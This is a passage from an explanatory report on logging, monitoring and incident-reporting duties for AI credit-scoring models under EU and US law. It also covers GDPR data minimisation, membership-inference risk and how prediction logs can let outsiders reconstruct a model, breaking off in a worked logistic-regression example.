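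The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 attaches its heaviest duties to high-risk systems. Some are stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, marking exams and judging whether a person can repay a loan. Others are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while the deployer uses it under its own authority. If the lender did business in the EU, its model supplier would be the provider and the lender would be the deployer.

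Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as amended in July 2026, shows how the duties fall:

| Duty | Who owes it | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life | Provider | 12 |
| Keep technical documentation for 10 years after the system goes on the market | Provider | 18 |
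| Keep the automatic logs for at least six months | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | 19 and 26 |
| Monitor the system in use, following the provider's instructions | Deployer | 26 |
| Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life | Provider | 72 |
| Tell the provider, and then the authorities, about a serious incident | Deployer | 26 |
| Report a serious incident to the authorities by a deadline | Provider, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider | 73 |

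Article 12 doesn't specify exactly what most logs must contain. They must record events that help people identify risks and major modifications, and that help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. Only remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition on street cameras, have a minimum list: the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A regulator would have good grounds to reject a credit-model supplier's argument that a timestamp and a score are enough, because nobody could reconstruct a refusal or find a broken data feed from them.

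Who keeps the logs depends on where the model runs. A lender that runs the model on its own servers has the logs, and the supplier may have none. If the lender sends applications to the supplier's servers, both may hold logs, and both must then keep them.

The lender must also put competent people with authority in charge of human oversight, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It monitors the model by following the supplier's instructions for use, which must state the expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. If the instructions are vague, the lender has little to check the model against. If the lender retrains the model in a way that the supplier's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance, it could become the model's provider and take on all of a provider's duties.

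A financial institution that follows EU rules on internal governance thereby fulfils the Article 26 monitoring duty, and it keeps the logs with its other regulatory records. Its financial supervisor normally enforces the Act too. The text does not extend this treatment to the duty to tell others about serious incidents.

### The provider's monitoring plan

Under Article 72 the supplier must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how the model performs, to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The supplier must describe how it will do this in a monitoring plan. Deployers may provide some of the data, but the article does not specify what they must provide, so the lender and the supplier would need to settle that in their contract.

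The original Act required the European Commission to set a binding template for these plans by 2 February 2026. The Commission later proposed to drop the template and issue guidance instead. The final amendment, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, requires the Commission to adopt guidance "including a template" by 2 September 2027, but the template will not be binding.

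That makes it harder for regulators to compare systems, as they hoped to do. If one supplier reports errors by age group and another by region, an authority cannot tell which model treats young applicants worse. But a single compulsory form would have had to suit both a credit model and the safety controls of a lift. A few compulsory figures for each type of system might serve regulators better, though the amended article does not provide for them.

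### When the duties begin

The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to apply. Those duties now apply to stand-alone systems, including credit models, from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. They apply to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected.

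In practice, the new dates also cover Articles 72 and 73, which require providers to monitor high-risk systems and report incidents. The postponement formally applies only to Chapter III of the Act, and these articles are in Chapter IX, which has applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so until those rules apply, there are no high-risk systems for the two articles to cover.

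Many older systems will remain exempt for longer. When a private company's system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. The lender could therefore keep using version 3.2 of its credit model, unchanged, without taking on the new duties. This gives companies an incentive to leave models alone, which is odd from a monitoring point of view because concept drift does most damage to models that nobody updates.

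### Deadlines for reporting a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For a credit model, the most likely serious incident is unlawful discrimination.

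A provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It normally has at most 15 days, counted from when it learns of the incident or, in some cases, from when the deployer does. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident involves critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", broadly one that harms people in several member states. The provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete report and complete it later. Reports usually go to a national authority, but they generally go to the Commission's AI Office if a company has built the system on its own general-purpose AI model.

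### What the lender must log, and what follows an incident

Suppose the lender operates in the EU and installs version 3.3 of the credit model, a significant redesign, in January 2028. The Act does not prescribe the following record, but it would let an investigator reconstruct a refusal:

| Item | Invented example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Application number instead of a name | 2028-031877 | Links the score to a later complaint or repayment record |
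| Date and time | 14 February 2028, 10:42 | Shows which data feeds and rules were in force |
| Model version | 3.3 | Lets someone run the same model again |
| Inputs as the model received them | Income €2,900 a month; debts €4,000; credit history 14 months | Reveals missing or wrong data |
| Score and cut-off | 571; 580 | Explains the refusal |
| Decision and any override | Refused; no override | Shows what people did with the score |

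Keeping these records for six months, the legal minimum, would cover 240,000 applications, but that is too short for this model. It predicts whether a borrower will default within 12 months, and a lender that deleted each log after six could not compare the prediction with the outcome. Articles 19 and 26 call for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which here suggests at least a year plus time for analysis. Keeping the logs for eighteen months would mean storing 720,000 records. Data-protection law may favour earlier deletion.

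On Monday 6 March 2028, an analyst at the lender finds out why approvals among applicants under 25 have fallen. Version 3.3 treats a credit history shorter than two years as if it contained missed payments. EU consumer credit law forbids discrimination on grounds that include age unless objective criteria justify the difference, and a coding mistake is unlikely to do so. The lender concludes that it has a serious incident.

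The organisation using the model must report an incident to the supplier immediately, then to any importer or distributor and the authority. If it has reason to think the model endangers people's fundamental rights, it must also suspend the model. It would then need its agreed fallback, such as a return to version 3.2.

The supplier must report by 21 March at the latest. Because the 15 days may run from the day the lender learned of the problem, a lender that waited until 16 March to tell its supplier could leave it only five days to report. If other lenders' use of version 3.3 had made this a widespread infringement, the deadline would have been 8 March.

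Meanwhile the supplier has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has informed the authorities. An engineer who overwrote version 3.3 with a repaired version that afternoon might unintentionally break this rule, so the supplier should preserve a copy. Once the authority receives the supplier's report, it has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. It can demand the logs from the supplier with a reasoned request, but has to keep them confidential.

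### The United States

No general US federal law gives private companies comparable duties to log and monitor AI. Lenders, however, have an older duty under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. They must keep a consumer's application and the information used to evaluate it for 25 months after announcing their decision. A lender that receives 40,000 applications a month would have to keep a million records. The regulation was written for credit decisions of every kind, so it doesn't require lenders to check whether a model's accuracy is declining.

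In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. Rao and colleagues cite it for requiring continuous monitoring. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely impact. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor its performance and harmful effects, train its operators and offer those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

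An agency that used the lender's model to decide who received a government-backed loan would probably have to follow M-25-21, but the lender itself would not. The memorandum also lets agencies decide how to monitor, without a standard log or an incident deadline like the EU's. It relies on internal management and public inventories of AI uses, so an outsider may learn that a model exists but be unable to inspect its decisions.

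The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before sale and afterwards relies heavily on reports of harm. Manufacturers generally have 30 calendar days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. They have five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Manufacturers keep their files on each event for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer.

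The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan for devices that will change. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, such as retraining on scans from new hospitals, and explains how it will test them and what could go wrong. It can then make those changes without a new application for each one. The FDA can also order follow-up studies of certain devices, but it has no general rule requiring every AI device to log each output for inspection.

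People can report harm only if they notice it. When AI software misses a tumour, the radiologist may miss it too, and by the time another doctor finds it, perhaps nobody will connect the missed diagnosis with the software. Routinely comparing the software's outputs with later diagnoses would catch more of these errors. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect drift.

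Colorado has gone further than most states in regulating AI. It passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, but replaced it with a narrower one before the original took effect. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, including loan decisions.

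Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires deployers to keep the records needed to demonstrate compliance for at least three years after each decision. These may include model version numbers and logs of changes. Developers must keep their own records for three years. Within 30 days of refusing someone, a deployer must explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain how to correct wrong data and request a human review. The law does not require deployers to measure a model's accuracy continuously or to make EU-style incident reports to the state.

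The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general published draft rules on 6 October, held a hearing on 26 October and must adopt final rules by the start date. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a lawsuit brought against the earlier law by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the new one, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended. But on 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still treated 1 January as the compliance date, so a lender would be unwise to count on a delay.

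California's rules on automated decisions begin on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only if a business makes a significant decision without human involvement, and that having an employee approve each result is not enough to count as involvement. Colorado's law also covers a score that a loan officer weighs alongside other evidence. A company that gives that officer the training, information and authority to overrule the score could avoid California's rules but would still have to keep the records Colorado requires.

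| | EU AI Act | M-25-21 | FDA | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Federal agencies | Mainly device manufacturers | Developers and deployers of tools that influence important decisions |
| Records | Automatic logs for at least six months; technical documents for 10 years | Inventory of uses and proof of required practices | Files on harmful events | Compliance records for at least three years |
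| Monitoring in use | Required | Required for high-impact uses | Depends on the device and its approval | No general duty |
| Incident report | Normally within 15 days | No general deadline | Normally within 30 days | None on the EU model |

### Cost, conflicting rules and records for show

Businesses object most often to the cost. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, complained that Colorado had published no estimate of what its rules would cost. The Chamber also criticised a draft rule that would require a deployer to give a consumer, within 15 days, a list of every third party that held relevant data. It wanted at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations, or a grace period.

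Storage is a small part of the expense. If each of the lender's records takes up 5 kilobytes, three years of them come to 7.2 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Most of the money pays for people to trace data through suppliers, investigate alarms, answer requests and keep the records secure. The lender also risks penalties, which ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts at up to $20,000 per violation. If 2% of the lender's applicants lived in Colorado and it refused 40% of them, it would owe 320 explanations a month. Sending none of them in a month could in theory cost $6.4 million, if each missing explanation counted as a violation. The law includes a right to cure violations, so the likely bill is much lower.

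Colorado's attorney general replied that he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. The Chamber answered that this promise isn't binding and gives businesses nothing firm to plan around. It has a point, especially if the final rules appear only days before they apply. EU lawmakers made more concrete concessions. They set later dates, simplified the documents for smaller companies and made the monitoring template non-binding. They say these changes reduce the burden without reducing protection, but that is hard to accept for the 16-month delay, during which people refused by a stand-alone system have no high-risk safeguards.

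Overlapping laws can also make a company do the same work twice. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups raised possible conflicts with existing laws. One dispute is over how specifically deployers must identify their sources of personal data. Colorado's statute requires them to disclose, on request, the "types, categories, and sources" of the data they used. The draft rules would make them name each source, down to individual data brokers, whereas the Chamber wants categories such as "public records" to suffice. Names would be more useful to the applicant, because someone refused over a wrong address needs to know which company to write to.

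Lawmakers have tried to remove some of the duplication. A lender need not send a separate Colorado notice if its federal credit notice contains everything the state requires. Holland & Knight (2026) lists further accommodations for insurers, health-care organisations and regulated medical devices. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of some systems have to report only breaches of fundamental rights if they already report incidents under equivalent laws. Retention periods are harder to reconcile. A lender subject to all of these rules could satisfy them by keeping everything for three years, but it would then hold 1.44 million people's applications, many of them for longer than it needed to check the model.

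A more damaging objection is that companies will keep records only for inspectors. The supplier writes its own monitoring plan and could choose lenient thresholds, and the lender could store every log without reading any. New duties could then add to the kind of paperwork that ING's staff resented without making any model safer. Weak enforcement would make this worse. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's law, individuals cannot sue, and many of the organisations likely to use automated decisions are exempt. In October, EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

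Regulators can reply that automatic logs are harder to embellish than a report written for an inspection, because the system creates them before anyone knows which decisions will matter. Article 72 also requires providers to analyse the data they collect, so storing it unread would not be enough. No one knows yet whether these duties will catch harmful errors that companies would otherwise have missed, because the EU has not yet applied them to any high-risk system. An inspector could still run a simple test by picking ten refusals from the past year at random and giving the lender a week to reproduce each score from its records, which would be hard for a lender that had kept logs only to appear compliant.

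## The case for collecting as little personal data as possible

A lender that can reproduce every score from the past 18 months holds the incomes, debts and payment histories of 720,000 people, including many it refused and will never do business with. Those records would be as useful to a thief or a nosy employee as to an inspector. People who put privacy first therefore want the lender to justify each item it keeps.

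Advocates of minimal collection object that monitoring spreads personal data to places the original decision did not require. When a loan applicant enters her income in a form, the lender needs it in only one database to score her. Monitoring then copies it into the prediction log, the monitoring supplier's servers, the file an analyst downloads to investigate an alarm, and the dataset for retraining the model. Engineers, validators and the supplier's support staff can then read a figure she gave to the loan department. The log can keep that figure for years, even though the lender may refuse her within a day.

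Every extra data store is another target for attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that each of those five stores has a 1% chance of a breach in any year and that breaches are independent. The chance of at least one breach is then 4.9% in a year and 14% over three years. Real breaches are not independent, because one stolen password may open several stores. But whatever the true probability is, the lender can reduce it by deleting a copy.

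### The GDPR and the prediction log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. If the lender operates in the EU, it is the controller of its prediction log, and any monitoring supplier it hires is normally a processor. Having to keep logs under the AI Act does not exempt the lender from the GDPR, because the amended Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, applies data-protection law to personal data that companies process to meet their duties under the Act.

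Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, the lender must collect data for specified purposes and may not then use them in a way incompatible with those purposes. The applicant supplied her income to get a loan. Checking that the model scored her correctly is closely linked to that purpose, so the lender has a good argument for monitoring. It would have a much weaker argument for using the log to target credit-card advertisements, or for letting the monitoring supplier use it to improve a product sold to other banks.

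Data minimisation limits the lender to data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. Someone reconstructing a refusal needs the exact inputs, but someone watching for drift may not. The lender could therefore keep a detailed record under tight control and send the monitoring supplier a coarser extract:

| Item | Lender's own record | Extract for the monitoring supplier |
|---|---|---|
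| Name and address | Left in the loan file | Left out |
| Identifier | Application number | Random code; only the lender can link it to the application |
| Time of decision | 14 February 2028, 10:42 | 14 February 2028 |
| Income | €2,900 a month | €2,500 to €2,999 |
| Debts | €4,000 | €2,500 to €4,999 |
| Credit history | 14 months | 12 to 23 months |
| Score and decision | 571; refused | 571; refused |

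The coarser extract makes some faults harder to find. If a data feed began to understate every income by €100, about a fifth of applicants would drop into a lower band. Most bands would gain about as many applicants as they lost, so the totals would barely change. The average of the exact incomes would reveal the error at once, and the lender could calculate that average itself and send only the result.

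Storage limitation means keeping data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires. A month may be enough to diagnose a broken feed, but checking forecasts of loan defaults takes over a year. A single retention period for the whole log would have to be long enough for the slowest use, so the lender should set a separate period for each use. The analyst's downloaded file also needs a deletion date, and it is probably the copy people are most likely to forget.

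The lender must also protect the log in proportion to the risk, for example by encrypting it and restricting access. It must notify the data-protection authority of a breach, normally within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to applicants is high, it must tell them too.

The contract with the monitoring supplier must require it to act only on the lender's instructions and to delete or return the data when the service ends. The supplier needs the lender's authorisation to bring in other processors. If it stores records with a cloud company and uses another company's AI system to summarise alerts, the applicant's data reach two more businesses. A serious breach of the GDPR's basic principles can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

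### When a log without names is still personal data

Replacing names with codes does not free the lender from these duties. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but coded data are only pseudonymised, because they can still be linked to people using additional information, such as a list matching codes to names, which the controller keeps separately and protects.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, considered the status of such data in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random code that only the SRB could link to a person. The SRB then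 faced five complaints that it had not told people their data would go to Deloitte.

The court rejected the argument of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, that pseudonymised data are always personal because someone holds the key. It held that the comments remained personal data for the SRB but might not be for Deloitte, provided that Deloitte could neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking with other data. The case arose under the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, which courts interpret in line with the GDPR.

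The SRB still lost on the duty to inform people. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), that duty applies when the controller collects the data, so it depends on whether the controller can identify the person at that time. The lender must therefore tell applicants which companies, or at least which categories of company, will receive their data, even if a monitoring supplier sees only codes.

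Under the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a monitoring supplier could not use the ruling to treat the lender's coded log as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, adopted the draft for public consultation in July. If a company analyses records on a controller's behalf, the EDPB asks whether the controller can identify the people in them. The lender can, so the log would be personal data in the supplier's hands too. Suppliers could answer that the court left open a different result for Deloitte, which was also working under contract. But the EDPB is concerned that controllers could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing, and a supplier that ignored its view would be taking a considerable legal risk.

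Even a recipient acting alone might be able to identify applicants from their financial details. Suppose the detailed log allows 50 levels of income, 200 levels of debt and 120 lengths of credit history. That makes 1.2 million combinations for 40,000 monthly applicants, and if the applicants were spread evenly, about 97% would have a unique combination. Real applicants cluster around common values, so the true share would be lower. A unique record must still be matched to a name, which a credit bureau that holds the same debts and payment history might be able to do. If the coarser extract had 800 combinations of input bands, each would contain 50 applicants on average, although the date and score would divide those groups further.

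Totals can also reveal information about individuals. If a branch's dashboard shows 41 refusals among 70 applicants in the morning and 42 among 71 at noon, anyone who saw the latest applicant walk in knows that person was refused. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which two salary totals reveal what a single engineer earns.

A contractual promise not to identify anyone helps, but the EDPB does not consider it equivalent to a legal ban and says it should only supplement technical protection. The EDPB also warns that identification becomes easier over time and that AI agents are likely to make it cheaper. A log that is anonymous to its recipient in 2026 may therefore become personal data by 2029, which is another reason to delete it.

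The definition of personal data has not changed since the ruling, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding that information is not necessarily personal for one organisation merely because another can identify the person. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the EDPB and the Supervisor answered that a definition should state what personal data is, rather than what it is not. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU's member states rejected the change in their negotiating position of October 2026 and instead added an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation.

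The member states would also let organisations use personal data without consent to develop or operate AI, on the ground of "legitimate interest". Companies often rely on that ground already, but its use for training has been legally contested. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and that any part of the text could still change. Until the institutions agree, the lender has to follow the existing GDPR and the court's interpretation of personal data.

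### People in the training data

Monitoring can also expose earlier borrowers whose records trained the model, even without a technical attack. A drift detector needs a baseline, and a lender that builds one from the training set may have to upload those borrowers' records to the monitoring tool. Summary figures are enough to compare average incomes, but a test that measures the similarity between individual records in two samples needs the records themselves. The borrowers may have repaid their loans years ago, but their records will stay in the baseline even if the lender promptly deletes its new logs.

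The less obvious danger is membership inference, which means working out from a model's outputs whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If a lender trained a model only on people who had restructured their debts, finding out that someone's record was in the data would reveal that they had been in financial trouble.

The attack works because some models are more confident about records they were trained on. An attacker who knows Anna's details collects similar records and trains 100 models, including Anna's record in the training data for half of them. The attacker then uses each model to predict Anna's outcome and notes its confidence, *p*, in the right answer. Converting *p* to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), usually brings the distribution of these values closer to a bell curve.

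Suppose the models trained on Anna's record average 3.0 on this scale, equivalent to 95% confidence, and the others average 1.5, or 82%. Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. The lender's real model returns 2.9. That result is about 49 times as likely if the model was trained on Anna's record as if it was not:

exp[((2.9 − 1.5)² − (2.9 − 3.0)²) / (2 × 0.5²)] = exp(3.9) ≈ 49

This is strong evidence but not proof. If the attacker had expected only one in 100 such people to be in the training set, the probability that Anna was there would rise to about one in three.

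In an early demonstration, Shokri and colleagues (2017) attacked models they had trained on shopping records using Google's and Amazon's commercial services. Random guessing would have been right half the time, but the attack reached a median accuracy of 94% against the Google model and 74% against the Amazon one. Carlini and colleagues (2022), who developed the likelihood-ratio method used on Anna, later argued that an attack should be judged less by its average accuracy than by how many members it finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members. An attack that does little better than chance on most people may still expose a few with near certainty.

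Recent results depend heavily on the type of model. Duan and colleagues (2024) found that attacks on the original training data of large language models did barely better than guessing in most tests. *TabPATE* (2026) found leakage in a newer kind of system, a general model for tables that reads labelled examples each time it makes a prediction. Attacks to determine whether a person's record was among those examples succeeded to some degree in all four settings tested, including one where the attacker saw only the predicted label and could not alter the examples. Removing confidence scores from a monitoring feed would therefore give an attacker less information but might not stop the attack.

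Explanations of a model's output can also leak information about its training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) found that explanations calculated from a model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to tiny changes in each input, could reveal whether a particular record was in that data. Methods that altered the inputs and observed the effect leaked much less. An explanation that shows an applicant a similar past borrower may disclose a training record outright.

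For the lender's credit model, copying the baseline is probably the greater risk, because a thief who stole it could read the records directly. A simple model trained on hundreds of thousands of loans changes very little when one ordinary borrower is removed, so an attacker studying the model has little to measure. People with unusual finances are more exposed, as is anyone in a small training set.

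### Three examples of retained data

A company cannot fully control what later happens to the data it keeps. The lender could lose control of its records through a lawsuit, a supplier's breach or a bankruptcy, as companies did in the following cases, although none of these cases involved a credit model's monitoring log.

On 13 May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times had sued the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used its articles. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but now it had to store them because of a dispute that did not concern the users who had deleted them. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved.

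In November the magistrate judge also ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The chats dated from 2022 to 2024, so OpenAI already had them before the preservation order. That earlier order did not affect business customers whose contracts provided for no retention, because OpenAI had no stored chats of theirs to preserve.

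OpenAI lost control of other data through Mixpanel, an analytics company that helped it study how people used the website for its developer platform. In November 2025 an attacker exported a dataset from Mixpanel's systems that included developers' names, email addresses and approximate locations. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, and said that the attacker had not broken into OpenAI's own systems and that no chats, passwords or payment details were exposed. The attacker could get only what OpenAI had sent to Mixpanel, so sending less would have reduced the damage. Random codes would have been enough to count page visits, and they are far less useful than email addresses to someone planning a phishing attack.

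Character.AI, whose users chat with AI companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), the attorneys general objected to any sale of those conversations. In early December the company announced a winning bid for the platform, subject to court approval, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). If the court approves the sale, the buyer will receive user data with the platform, including adults' conversations but not the accounts or data of under-18s. If the lender's monitoring supplier went bankrupt, the contract's deletion clause would still formally bind it, but the lender might have to persuade an administrator with few staff and many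 creditors to carry out the deletion.

### Finding discrimination without knowing who belongs to a group

The hardest objection to collecting less data is that it can hide discrimination. Suppose 2,000 of the lender's 40,000 monthly applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and a new version of the model cuts their approval rate from 60% to 50%. The overall rate falls by only half a percentage point. The standard error of a month-to-month change in that rate is about 0.35 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. If the lender knew who belonged to the group, it would see a 10-point fall with a standard error of about 1.6 points, which chance would almost never produce.

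A model can discriminate even when ethnicity is left out of it, because postcodes or shopping habits can act as substitutes. Leaving ethnicity out also makes the discrimination harder to find. American lenders have long faced this difficulty, since Regulation B generally forbids them to ask applicants for non-mortgage loans about their race. Some lenders estimate race from surnames and neighbourhoods, which introduces errors.

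The GDPR generally prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not special categories. The lender can therefore follow the ordinary rules when it compares approval rates for applicants under 25 with those for older applicants, but it needs an exception to compare rates between ethnic groups.

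Article 4a of the amended AI Act provides one. The original Act gave such permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The amended Act extends it to deployers of high-risk systems, such as the lender, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the main changes. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation explains that a deployer's own actions can cause bias, as can systems outside the high-risk category. The permission already applies, so that providers can look for bias before their high-risk duties begin.

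Those newly covered may use it only for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. In every case the processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The lender would first have to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do this effectively. It can use synthetic applicants to test how the model responds when a postcode changes, but not to measure how often the model refuses real members of a minority.

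Strict necessity should also limit how many people the lender asks. If minority applicants made up 5% of a random sample of 4,500, or 225 people, a gap of 10 percentage points between their approval rate and everyone else's would be about three standard errors, enough to justify an investigation. The lender would therefore find it hard to justify collecting the ethnicity of all 40,000 applicants. It would have to allow for people refusing to answer, though, because those who expect discrimination may be the least willing to state their ethnicity.

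The remaining conditions in Article 4a, as Future of Life Institute reproduces them, would shape the test as follows:

| Condition | What the lender would do |
|---|---|
| Limits on re-use, with up-to-date security and pseudonymisation | Store ethnicity under a code, apart from the loan files |
| Strict, documented control of access | Admit two named analysts and record each time they open the data |
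| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | Run the test on its own systems |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set an end date before collecting anything |
| A written record of why the processing was necessary | Explain why synthetic or anonymised data would not do |

The ban on access by others complicates outside monitoring. The text makes no express exception for processors, so the lender would take a risk by sending ethnicity data to its monitoring supplier. It also could not send the data to the model supplier, which may be the only company able to repair the model. The lender could still send the model supplier a summary, such as approval rates of 50% and 60% for two ethnic groups, and test the repaired version itself.

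Deployers do not have to use the permission in Article 4a, so a lender that would rather not know how its model treats minorities can choose not to check, although it remains bound by discrimination law. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but they may not have data on the people a particular lender refuses.

The deletion rule fits a single investigation better than permanent monitoring. After the lender corrects the bias in version 3.3, it must delete the ethnicity data, so it would have to ask a new sample of applicants to check whether version 3.4 had brought the bias back. If a rejected applicant complained two years later, the lender could show the regulator its method and summary results, but neither the lender nor the regulator could repeat the test on the original data.

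## The case for keeping the model secret from those who monitor it

A prediction log contains information about the model as well as the applicants. Each row pairs the model's inputs with its score, and someone with enough rows can work out how the model calculates the score. Removing names and addresses does not prevent this. Model suppliers therefore want limits on monitoring that go beyond protecting personal data.

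### Why owners want secrecy

Suppose the supplier spent two years and $3 million buying old loan records, testing which facts predict default, and fitting the credit model. The finished model may be a list of weights short enough to email. A rival that obtained the list could sell the same scores without paying for that work, and the supplier would have less reason to invest in the next version.

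Trade-secret law protects a supplier only while the supplier guards the secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets three conditions, which the Court of Justice of the European Union repeats in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling on credit scores. People in the field must not generally know the information or have ready access to it, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A supplier that let every client's contractors see its model's weights without a confidentiality agreement would struggle to meet the third condition. The directive also allows a company to discover a secret by testing a product it lawfully holds, unless a contract or another legal duty forbids this.

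Secrecy can protect other people too. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that someone who has learned how a fraud or spam filter works can often evade it. A copied model also makes it easier to find out whether a person's data was used in training (membership inference) or to reconstruct their records. In one test, the researchers reconstructed recognisable faces of all 40 people whose photographs had trained a face-recognition model. Reconstructing them through the online service alone would have taken about 800,000 queries. Copying the model first took 41,216 queries, and the rest of the attack ran on the researchers' own computer.

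### What monitoring can reveal

| Monitoring data | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|
| Inputs with exact scores | The weight the model gives to each input |
| Explanations of scores | The same weights, from fewer records |
| Names of the features | Which facts the supplier found useful after years of testing |
| Thresholds | How much risk the lender accepts, or how large a payment can be before a fraud model flags it |
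| System prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a language model) | The full instructions, from a single record |
| Baseline | What the people in the training data were like |

Even the way a model groups its inputs can reveal something about its training data. Amazon's service divided numerical inputs into bands that each held an equal share of the training records. Tramèr and colleagues found the bands' edges by gradually changing an input until the output jumped. For a credit model, the edges of the income bands would show how income was distributed among the supplier's past borrowers.

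### How a log becomes a copy

Logistic regression, a common way to predict a yes-or-no outcome, shows most clearly how copying works. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the total into a probability, *p*. Taking the log odds reverses that last step:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = constant + weight₁ × input₁ + weight₂ × input₂ + …

Each row of a log therefore gives one linear equation, in which only the constant and the weights are unknown. Suppose a model predicts default from two inputs, and a log contains these three applicants:

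| Applicant | Debts (thousands of euros) | Missed payments | Probability of default | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 4.74% | −3.0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 11.92% | −2.0 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 35.43% | −0.6 |

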